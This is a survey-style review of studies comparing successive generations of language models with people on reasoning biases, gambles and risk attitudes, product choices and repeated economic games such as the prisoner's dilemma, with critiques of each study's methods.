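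A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, backfired. Compared with the rational-investor instruction alone, it lowered the share of rational answers on the three prospect theory questions by 29 points and raised the share of human-like answers by 20 points. Bini and colleagues suspect information overload. A description of how people choose may also give a model a pattern to copy, even when followed by an instruction not to.

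### GPT-5 and GPT-5.2

All four leading models in that study passed the conjunction question in every run, but the newer GPT-5 still makes conjunction errors when the judgments are spread out. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used data from 553 Americans who had estimated, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states. Each person made 78 estimates, some about one state and others about two, such as Biden winning Ohio *and* Missouri, or Ohio *or* Missouri.

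The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each person, with that person's age, gender, education and home state in the prompt. They asked the model for first impressions, as the original experimenters had asked people, and kept only the last seven questions and answers in view to imitate a limited memory. The demographic details barely changed the error rates.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" estimates above the estimate for one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
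| "Or" estimates below the estimate for one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of the "and" errors that were above both parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |

The sum of people's estimates for Biden and Trump in the same state was also off from 100 percent by 25 points on average, while GPT-5's estimates almost always added up to exactly 100. GPT-5 might have done well because it knew how the election had turned out, so the researchers repeated the test with 100 of the profiles and the 2028 election, naming only the parties. GPT-5's error rates fell further, to 13 percent for "and" and 15 percent for "or".

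Part of the gap between GPT-5 and people may come from steadier estimates rather than better reasoning. The study counts any violation of the rules of probability as an error, even one of a single point. Someone who thinks two events are almost equally likely, and whose estimates vary by a few points from one question to the next, will break the rules by accident. A model whose estimates hardly vary will do so less often, even if it understands probability no better. Imannezhad and colleagues didn't test any earlier models, so their results show that GPT-5 differs greatly from people, but not whether it differs more than GPT-4 did.

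*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compares guilt judgments from two generations of models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Both models read six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. The order of the parts should not matter, but in an earlier experiment with 120 judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and laypeople, people gave more weight to what they read last. Half of the trials also included an intermediate rating after the first part.

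| | Innocence last | Guilt last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o, which made its responses less like people's. It differed from people most clearly in the trials with two ratings, where GPT-4o had matched the human effect almost exactly.

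In people, giving an intermediate rating strengthened the effect of whichever evidence came last, making the final rating lower after evidence of innocence and higher after evidence of guilt. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders. In GPT-5.2, it raised the final rating when the evidence of guilt came last and made almost no difference when the evidence of innocence did. GPT-5.2 was further from people than GPT-4o in the size of the order effect, but slightly closer in how it responded to being asked twice.

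Bessis and colleagues also tried three prompts that might reduce the bias. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its order effect by about 0.3 points, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its answer increased its order effect by about 0.4 points. The order still affected both models' answers under every prompt.

Newer models are not always better at resisting intuition, either. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the effects of policies, including cases where the true effect is counterintuitive. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4.1, which got only 43 percent of the hardest counterintuitive cases right, where guessing would get 33 percent. But Claude Opus 4.6 got 65 percent of the counterintuitive cases right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model from a lower tier, got 74 percent.

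### Why beliefs and preferences may move in opposite directions

Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures that they did not test. More training data and computing power may help newer models answer statistical questions correctly, and training on human feedback may make the models' preferences more like those of the people who give the feedback.

The difference may also come from what developers can check. If a model answers that the ball costs 10 cents, a grader can mark it wrong, even if many people would give the same answer. Enough training on such grades should remove human errors. But no grader can mark a model wrong for preferring a sure 500 to an even chance of 1,000. The model's choice then depends more on its training text and on what human raters like, both of which come from people.

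Some preferences do break a rule, but only when someone compares two answers. Choosing the sure gain conflicts with choosing the gamble on the loss only when the two are taken as a pair, and the study's prompt told models to treat the two scenarios as completely separate. The remaining errors of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are similar, because no single guilt rating or election estimate is wrong until it is compared with another answer. Whether newer models still make an error may therefore depend on whether a grader can mark a single answer wrong, which only partly matches the distinction between beliefs and preferences. This idea fits these studies but needs a direct test.

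Researchers sometimes count a preference as a reasoning error. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found biased answers in 18 to 57 percent of cases, with larger models often less biased. One of their examples offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so they count taking the 100 as biased, but a cautious person can rationally prefer it. On questions like this, a model could seem to lose a bias only because it has become more willing to take risks.

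### The newest models

No published study has yet compared GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 with people error by error. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) includes Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, but it measures models' reliability, and an unreliable model doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as people.

The closest evidence is in *Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, 2026), which gave 11 questions from bias research to 914 people and 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The study then trained a program to tell people from models by their answers alone, testing it each time on a model left out of the training data. Given a random person and a random model, the program rated the model as more machine-like about 99 percent of the time. Three questions worked as well as all 11.

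This shows that even very recent models answer differently from people, but not that they make fewer human errors. Most biases show up only when researchers compare two versions of a question, and Dgani and colleagues used only one version of each. Some questions may also distinguish models from people for simple reasons. One asks how many different two-person committees can be formed from a group of ten. A model that calculates the exact answer, 45, every time would stand out from people who guess.

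A model that avoids an error when answering for itself may still be able to imitate it, but newer models have not consistently become better or worse at this. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) asked models to predict people's biased choices, including how the biases changed when a conversation became more demanding. GPT-4.1 did best. GPT-5 did worst and often predicted the opposite of the human change, although that reversal was only marginally significant. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, compared models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 with 1,100 people and report that the models reproduced human biases precisely, with notable differences between models.

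The newer of two Claude models imitated people better. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave models hundreds of personas, each with a stated tendency to reflect before answering, and had them take two four-question reflection tests that 473 people also took. One test was established and the other was new, so there were no published human answers to it for the models to have learned. The table shows the share of responses that gave the tempting wrong answer. The human figure for the established test is adjusted for people who had seen the questions before.

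| | Established test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly, even for personas that were supposed to be unreflective. Comparing it with Sonnet 5 doesn't isolate the effect of model generation, because Sonnet 5 ran with its thinking mode on and Sonnet 4.6 with it off, and Weatherhead and colleagues found that this setting affects the errors. Errors were also spread differently across personas than across people, which Sonnet 5's average on the established test doesn't show. In the three models that made errors, 49 to 82 percent of personas got all four new questions right, compared with 8 percent of people. Most of the remaining personas got none or one right, whereas 69 percent of people got one to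 three right.

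## Do newer models weigh risks and prices as people do?

Bini and colleagues' six preference questions were too few to show whether newer models' attitudes to risk are becoming more human. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 90 gambles to compare four successive OpenAI models with 747 people. GPT-4.1, the newest of the four, gambled about as often as people did, but not on the same gambles.

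### Four GPT models and 90 gambles

Each problem offered a sure amount or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. There were 30 problems of each kind:

- Mixed gambles set a sure 0 against a gamble that could win or lose, such as winning 40 or losing 20.
- Gain gambles set a sure gain against a larger uncertain one, such as a sure 35 or an even chance of 98 or nothing.
- Loss gambles did the same with losses.

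The people and the models started with 500 points and saw the result of each choice. The people, whose average age was 21, saw the gambles as pie charts and earned a bonus that depended on their results. The models read the gambles as text, and each played 30 sessions. The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo (which the study calls GPT-4), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All are conversational models, so the study compares generations without mixing in reasoning models.

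Wang and colleagues explained the choices with an extended version of prospect theory. A gamble that wins G or loses L has the value

U_gamble = 0.5 × G^α − 0.5 × λ × L^α,

where an α below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity and λ is loss aversion. A sure gain of S is worth S^α and a sure loss of S is worth −λ × S^α. As before, a decisiveness parameter β turns the difference in value into a choice rate, here called q.

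The extension is a general pull towards or away from gambling, whatever the amounts. If b is the strength of this pull, from −1 to 1, then

P(gamble) = b + (1 − b) × q if b is positive, and (1 + b) × q if b is negative.

When the two options are equally valuable, q is 0.5, so a b of 0.2 raises the gambling rate to 60 percent and a b of −0.2 lowers it to 40 percent. The study fits one b, called approach, to the gain gambles and another, called avoidance, to the loss gambles, but none to the mixed gambles. Prospect theory with these two terms described the people and all four models better than prospect theory alone did.

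The table shows whether each model differed significantly from people.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling rate, all problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gambling rate, mixed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gambling rate, gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gambling rate, losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss aversion (λ) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Diminishing sensitivity (α) | No | No | No | No |
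| Approach | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decisiveness (β) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4.1 has the fewest differences from people, but no model is closest to them on everything. Of the models in this table, GPT-4.1 is the best choice for simulating how often people gamble, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o are better for studying how people react to possible losses. GPT-4.1's choices were also more consistent than people's, whereas those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about as noisy as people's.

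Even the match in the overall gambling rate is ambiguous. A player who always maximised expected value would gamble on 55 percent of these problems, and GPT-4.1 came very close to that rate too. Because people and such a player gamble about equally often, a model that moves towards that rate may be getting more human-like, more rational or neither.

The loss aversion results suggest that newer models may match neither people nor expected-value calculations. The average λ fell from 2.72 in GPT-3.5 to 0.57 in GPT-4.1. If α is 1, a player offered an even chance of winning 40 or losing some amount accepts losses up to about 15 with a λ of 2.72, and up to about 70 with a λ of 0.57. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models rely more on calculating expected value, perhaps because their training rewards mathematically optimal advice. But a player who did that would weigh gains and losses equally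 and have a λ of about 1. A player with a λ of 0.57 accepts bets that lose money on average, such as an even chance of winning 40 or losing 54.

The fitting procedure didn't allow λ to go below 0.5. An average of 0.57 means that most sessions were close to this limit, and at most four of the 30 could have had a λ of 1 or more. GPT-4.1 clearly wasn't loss-averse in this task, but 0.57 is a poor estimate of how far below 1 its λ was.

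### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Each "No" in the table means only that the test did not detect a difference. With 30 sessions per model, it could easily miss one. For avoidance, the difference between GPT-4.1 and people had a p-value of 0.117, which is weak evidence of a difference but doesn't show that there is none.

GPT-4.1 must differ from people on at least one measure where the table shows no significant difference. It took significantly more mixed gambles than people did, but its rates on gains, on losses and overall did not differ significantly from theirs. The overall rate is the average of the rates for gains, losses and mixed gambles, so if GPT-4.1 matched people exactly on gains and losses, its extra mixed gambles would raise its overall rate above theirs.

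To show that a model matches people, researchers need to decide beforehand the largest gap they will accept, such as 3 percentage points, and then check that the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls within that limit. The margin also has to reflect that 30 runs of one model are not equivalent to responses from 30 different people.

### Loss aversion in later models

Later models seem to have little loss aversion, but they don't show GPT-4.1's apparent preference for losing bets. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gave nine post-trained models gambles with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. Their estimated loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with the study's two human benchmarks of 2.25 and 1.96. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found a λ of about 1 in the thinking versions of Qwen 3.

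Several of the newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94 percent of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10 percent of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, most models preferred the sure amount, a mild form of human caution that affected only ties. Marks and Vollberg didn't collect human choices on the same gambles, so it's uncertain how much these models differ from people.

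Both studies also asked about feelings. In Wang and colleagues' task, players rated their happiness after every two or three choices. All four models reported higher baseline happiness than people did, and past results affected the ratings of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for longer than they affected people's. Marks and Vollberg found that models' ratings of how an outcome would feel did not reliably explain their choices any better than the amounts of money did, so the models' reported moods should not be used to explain their choices.

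### Reasoning models and conversational models

Reasoning and conversational models can differ more from each other than the model generations Wang and colleagues compared. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | A sure 3,500 | 4,000 and 3,500 |
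| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair appeared once with gains and once with losses. The researchers either stated the probabilities or showed a simulated history of 20 or 100 payoffs from each option. They also varied the order of the options and the explanation they asked for, which made 324 questions per model.

The choice rates of the three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical payoff maximiser. For the four leading conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. None of the seven was much like people, as the highest correlation with people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones.

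GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 differ in type as well as generation, so the gap between them doesn't show what a new generation changes. The study's open models allow a cleaner test of type. They include three pairs, from Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, each with a conversational version and a reasoning or mathematical version of the same size and generation. In all three pairs, the reasoning or mathematical version was much closer to the payoff maximiser. It was also slightly less like people than the conversational version in the two Qwen pairs, but slightly more like people in the Olmo pair.

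Training for reasoning therefore moves models towards maximising payoffs more reliably than it moves them away from human choices. A model can also move closer to both or further from both. Larger open models, for example, tended to be closer than smaller ones to both human choices and payoff-maximising choices.

### What three pairs of gambles can show

The choices of people in the study had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of the payoff maximiser. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the gambles they chose, which resemble the classic problems where people depart from expected value. A model that maximises payoffs will look unlike people on such gambles almost by definition, but it would look more human on problems where most people choose the option with the higher expected value.

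The gambles also differ in how much a person gives up by choosing the option that is worth less. In the first pair, one option is worth only about 1 percent more than the other, so a person could reasonably ignore the difference, but this choice counts as much towards the correlation as any other.

A statistical check confirmed that random variation in the models' answers did not explain the split between reasoning and conversational models. But the check resampled answers to the same three pairs of gambles, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other gambles. The study also gives no noise ceiling for the human data, so it is hard to know how much higher than 0.42 a model could have scored.

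To the researchers' surprise, people resembled the reasoning models in reacting little to the order of the options or to the switch from gains to losses, while the conversational models reacted strongly. People may still have had the usual biases, because the framing score can miss them. The score compares how often a group chooses an option as a gain with how often it rejects the same option as a loss, and equal rates get a perfect score. A payoff maximiser gets one because the better of two gains becomes the worse of two losses. But so would a group in which 20 percent gamble on winning 5,000 and 80 percent gamble on losing 5,000, although this is exactly the shift from caution to gambling that prospect theory describes. A model that always takes the sure amount scores zero.

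The order score is limited in a different way, because the human rates are averages over many people. If some favour the first option and others the second, the two tendencies cancel out.

Averages can also make a model's choices look more human than they are. In the fitted version of prospect theory for described gambles, both people and GPT-4.1 had a decisiveness close to zero for losses, meaning their choices split roughly evenly. Among people, an even split could come from individuals with firm but opposite preferences, whereas GPT-4.1's comes from one model answering differently across runs or versions of the question. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for people of 0.01 to 189.

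Showing past payoffs instead of stating probabilities made all seven leading models more like people and less like the maximiser. The change was large for the conversational models and smaller for the reasoning models. But people became more like the maximiser when they saw past payoffs, so some of the reasoning models' increased resemblance to people probably came from a change in people's choices rather than in the models'.

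### Newer generations and expected value

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models moved towards maximising payoffs from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. They had each model choose between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. They then estimated the sure amount at which the model stopped gambling. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers, a model that turned down a sure 9 tokens but accepted 10 would get an estimate of about 9.5, which the study treats as risk-neutral.

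Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The switch points of smaller tiers did not change steadily; GPT-5.4 nano, for example, switched at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, though, every tier was within half a token of neutrality.

The researchers ran all these models without a separate reasoning stage, although some prompts asked for an explanation before the answer. The difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't depend on the newer model reasoning at length before each choice. Training for reasoning could still have contributed, because its effects may persist when the reasoning stage is off.

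Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using choices set in more realistic stories about matters such as crops, medical care and pensions. In six of the seven families, the newer model followed expected value more often. The older models could usually calculate expected value too, but the details of the story more often outweighed it in their choices. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, 35 percent of its explanations made no use of the story, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5.6. Explanations don't always show why a model made a choice, but these are consistent with the change in behaviour.

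The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one of them, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and chooses between a sure return of 5.5 percent a year and an even chance of 12 or 2 percent. The uncertain option averages 7 percent, but Opus 5 tended to choose the sure return even when it was well below that average. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same, though they were close to neutral in nearly all the other scenarios. GPT-5.6 also became more cautious as the stakes in simple money gambles rose from $10 to $10 million, as people do in experiments with real payoffs.

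Models may be more cautious in investment problems because their training data includes so much investment advice. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between assets described by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. All 12 were risk-averse, though to different degrees. A model that appears risk-neutral in choices involving tokens could therefore look quite human when choosing pension investments.

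Neither study had human participants. People are usually somewhat risk-averse, so the move towards risk neutrality probably took OpenAI's models further from human choices on the token gamble. But it isn't clear whether Opus 5's caution with pensions is closer than GPT-5.6's to what people would choose, or whether both models are more cautious than people would be.

### Treats and routine purchases

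Choices between products have no expected value to calculate, and reasoning made less difference there. Sun and colleagues used about 140,000 product choices to test a theory of how a setting changes people's decisions. The theory values a product as

u = a_Q × quality − a_P × price,

where a_Q and a_P are the weights on quality and price. A shopper first classifies the purchase as a treat or a practical need. A treat raises the weight on quality relative to the weight on price.

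Suppose a premium jar of jam scores 20 points higher on quality than the standard one and costs $4 more. A shopper with a quality weight of 1 and a price weight of 4 counts the extra quality as 20 and the extra price as 16, so they buy the premium jar. If their price weight were 6, the extra price would count as 24 and they would buy the standard one.

A model could also switch to the premium jar for a simpler reason, such as a fixed preference for expensive things whenever the prompt mentions a treat. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers raised the premium jar's price in ten steps, up to double, and separately varied its description. If the theory is right, the model's choices should depend less on price and more on quality when the prompt mentions a treat.

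The study covered 100 products and five kinds of cue, such as paying with a gift card rather than from a checking account. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product with a treat cue as with a practical one. Calling the purchase a reward rather than an ordinary purchase had the largest effect, and the gift card had the smallest.

The weights followed the theory much less well. The analysis covered 50 combinations of ten models and five kinds of cue, leaving out GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because they did not provide the necessary probabilities. Sensitivity to both price and quality changed as predicted in 26 percent of the combinations, close to the 25 percent expected if the direction of each change were random. Only one changed as predicted in 62 percent, and neither did in 12 percent. Counted separately, 57 of the 100 changes went in the predicted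 direction.

The models consistently preferred lower prices and higher quality, so random choice does not explain this result. There was also some evidence for the first step of the theory, in which the shopper classifies the purchase. When the prompt began with eight other purchases, changing them all from practical needs to treats raised the average share of premium choices from 49 to 74 percent. Cues also mattered most for products that were neither obvious treats nor obvious necessities. The models seemed to classify purchases somewhat as the theory describes, but did not consistently change how they weighed price and quality.

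The second step matters to a shop that wants to predict the effect of a price rise. A model with only a fixed preference for premium treats would predict the same reaction in both settings, whereas the theory predicts that people buying a treat would react less.

Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the setting. The two largest Qwen 3 models reacted less than the two smaller ones, but Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters reacted about three times as strongly as the 4-billion version. Qwen 3's thinking mode did not reduce the setting's effect on choices, and increased it in two of the four models. It produced the predicted changes in both weights in all four models when the cue explicitly told the model what to focus on, but results with the other cues were inconsistent. The study did not compare successive generations of the same tier, so it offers little evidence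 about whether newer models are improving.

The wording of the questions may explain why reasoning didn't make models ignore the setting. Each prompt describes a shopper's situation and asks which option "I" should choose, so the model is giving advice. Recommending a nicer jar of jam to someone who wants a treat is sensible, and more reasoning needn't change that advice. In the gambles, by contrast, the order of the options gives no information about which one is better.

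Sun and colleagues also did not ask people the same questions. They based their predictions on the theory and on earlier experiments, whose cues may have differed from theirs in important ways. Real shoppers might not change both weights for all five kinds of cue either, so the 26 percent measures how well the models fit the theory, and only indirectly how well they match people.

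## Do newer models play economic games as people do?

Some newer models play economic games more like people than their predecessors did, and others less, depending on the developer and the size of the model. OpenAI's small models almost stopped cooperating within about two generations, while Google's Flash models went from rarely cooperating to cooperating more than half the time. Even when a model cooperates about as often as people do, it tends to stick to one strategy, while a group of people would use several.

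### What it meant for GPT-4 to pass as human

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) had versions of ChatGPT play classic games and fill in a personality questionnaire in an early comparison, *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. Scimex's *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?* reports a human sample of 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. GPT-4 passed the test, but the older model's behaviour was "detectably non-human", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *A test of AI personalities and behavior*.

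For each game, the researchers drew one choice by the model and one by a random person, then checked which was more common among people. A model passed if its choice was the more common one at least as often as another random person's would be.

This test favours a model that always makes the most common choice. Suppose half of all people share a sum equally, 30 percent keep everything and 20 percent give away a tenth. A model that always shares equally ties with half of the people and beats the rest, while a randomly chosen person often loses. According to a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information, ChatGPT's preferences were much narrower than the range found among people.

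When GPT-4 differed from the typical person, it was usually more generous and cooperative. Mei and colleagues estimate that the chatbots acted as if they were maximising the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. If the partner cooperates, cooperating gives an average of 3 and defecting gives 2.5. If the partner defects, cooperating gives an average of 2.5 and defecting gives 1. A player who maximises the average therefore always cooperates.

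### Cooperation in 25 models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) collected 826,990 decisions from 25 models by seven developers across 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma just described. The models read the rules, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far, then chose between options with neutral labels such as J and F.

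The models behaved much alike in some kinds of game but differed widely in how often they cooperated. The standard deviation of their scores was 6 percent of the average in coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, and 11 percent in games of strategic depth, such as the beauty contest. The same calculation gives about 51 percent for the published cooperation rates, which range from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cover ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games.

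Affonso reports that cooperation fell in OpenAI's models, from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 nano, and rose in Google's, from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. The Google models are all from one tier, but the OpenAI series moves from mini to nano. Even within the GPT-4.1 generation, the nano model cooperated less than the mini model, at 15.1 percent versus 38.5 percent. The table below separates the tiers.

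| Tier | Cooperation rate, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| OpenAI mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
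| Anthropic Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Cooperation still collapses in OpenAI's small models under this check, falling from 50.3 to 6.3 percent among the mini models alone. The full-size models don't follow the same pattern. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 returned to a rate not clearly distinguishable from GPT-4.1's. Google's Flash models still show a rise in cooperation, while its Pro models fell by 20 points between two versions. Knowing a model's developer and generation is therefore not enough to predict how cooperative it will be.

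Defection nearly doubled from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, rising from about 50 to 94 percent. The study overstates this change when it warns that a company making that upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The number 33 is GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate divided by GPT-5 nano's (50.3 percent and 1.5 percent).

### The models faced different opponents

The study has two designs. In one, 16 mostly small models played each other, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. In the other, nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The fixed strategies include always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Each row of the table uses results from only one design, but comparisons between rows often mix the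 two.

Most of the models cooperate mainly when the opponent has just cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after an opponent's cooperation and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the figures were 68.5 and 5.1 percent. But opponents cooperated in 72 percent of the rounds Opus could respond to, compared with only 50 percent for Haiku.

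If opponents had cooperated with both models half of the time, Opus would have cooperated in 0.5 × 92.8 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 49 percent of those rounds and Haiku in 37 percent, a gap of 12 points instead of the published 32. This is a rough estimate, because a cooperative player also leads some opponents to cooperate. Affonso takes the published gap as a sign that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative, but much of the gap may come from how often their opponents cooperated.

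The same figures strengthen the case for the trends in the small models. After an opponent cooperated, GPT-4o mini cooperated 67.2 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 62.9 percent and GPT-5 mini 10.5 percent. In the Flash tier, the rate rose from 12.5 to 54.0 to 83.6 percent. The models in each series respond differently to the same move, so differences in their opponents can't fully explain the trends. Longer reasoning before each move probably doesn't explain them either, because turning on the thinking mode changed cooperation by only 0.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

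The rates for the larger models are less certain because each comes from only 56 to 90 trials. All nine models should have had the same number of trials but did not, so some may have faced a different mix of games and opponents.

### Which human rate to compare them with

Affonso compares the models with a human cooperation rate of about 37 percent, an average over experiments in which people played the prisoner's dilemma once. The models, however, played for ten rounds. Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can punish defection later.

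How often people cooperate can depend heavily on whether they keep the same partner. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, had people play 100 rounds with either one partner or a changing one. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, give the cooperation rates as 56.1 percent with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent with changing partners. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 56.8 percent is almost the same as people's rate with a fixed partner, but about twice their rate with changing partners.

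The five small, older open models that Gao and Raffo tested mostly did not show this difference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner, and two other models cooperated more when the partner kept changing. The size of the effect also varies in people. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* also found more cooperation with fixed partners, but cites earlier experiments that found similar rates in the two conditions. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a repeated game's parameters significantly affect how people play at the start.

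The first round allows a fairer comparison, because the opponent hasn't done anything yet. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that in earlier experiments, usually 40 to 60 percent of people cooperated in the first round. On the first day of the paper's own experiment, which used ten-round games, over 80 percent did.

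All four larger Claude models cooperated in every first round. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 89.7 percent of first rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.5 percent and GPT-5 nano in 2.4 percent. GPT-5 nano therefore cooperated far less often than people on any of these baselines, and the Claude models cooperated more often, though the models' figures also include games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

### The last round

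In the final round nobody can retaliate, so defecting always pays more. A player who expects the partner to see this should defect in the ninth round as well, and by the same argument in every earlier round. This reasoning is called *backward induction*, and people follow it only partly. According to Affonso, they usually cooperate in the last round 10 to 20 percent of the time.

None of the nine models with published figures for each round falls within that range. Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56 to 59 percent of last rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32.2 percent, which is closer to people than any of these three, including the newer Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the last round, and GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so at most 1.5 percent of the time.

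The low human average combines two kinds of player. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, 94 people played an average of 375 games each over 20 weekdays. About 40 percent cooperated to the end of a game as long as their partner did, even though this cost them money. Most of the others cooperated at first and then learned to defect in the last few rounds.

Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like the first kind of person, and Gemini 3 Pro, which still cooperated in 54 percent of ninth rounds, plays like the second. People use both strategies, so a simulated population built from either model alone would lack people who use the other one. In Mao and colleagues' data, players who refused to defect first seemed to keep cooperation from collapsing among the rest, so leaving them out could change how a whole simulated group behaves.

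The Claude models' explanations mention fairness even in the final round, so Affonso suggests that the models may value cooperation in itself. But the study can't rule out that they simply don't apply backward induction to these games.

### Predicting a player's next move

A model that plays differently from people might still predict them well. BehaviorBench, in its October 2026 version, tests this on records from MobLab, the online platform that also supplied the game data for Mei and colleagues. Its 12 tasks include three on games:

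- In the first-move task, the model sees the rules of a game and gives an opening move. Huang and colleagues repeat this many times and compare the distribution of moves with people's.
- In the next-move task, the model sees what one person did in earlier rounds and predicts that person's next move.
- In the cross-game task, the model sees a person's opening moves in other games and predicts the opening move in a new one.

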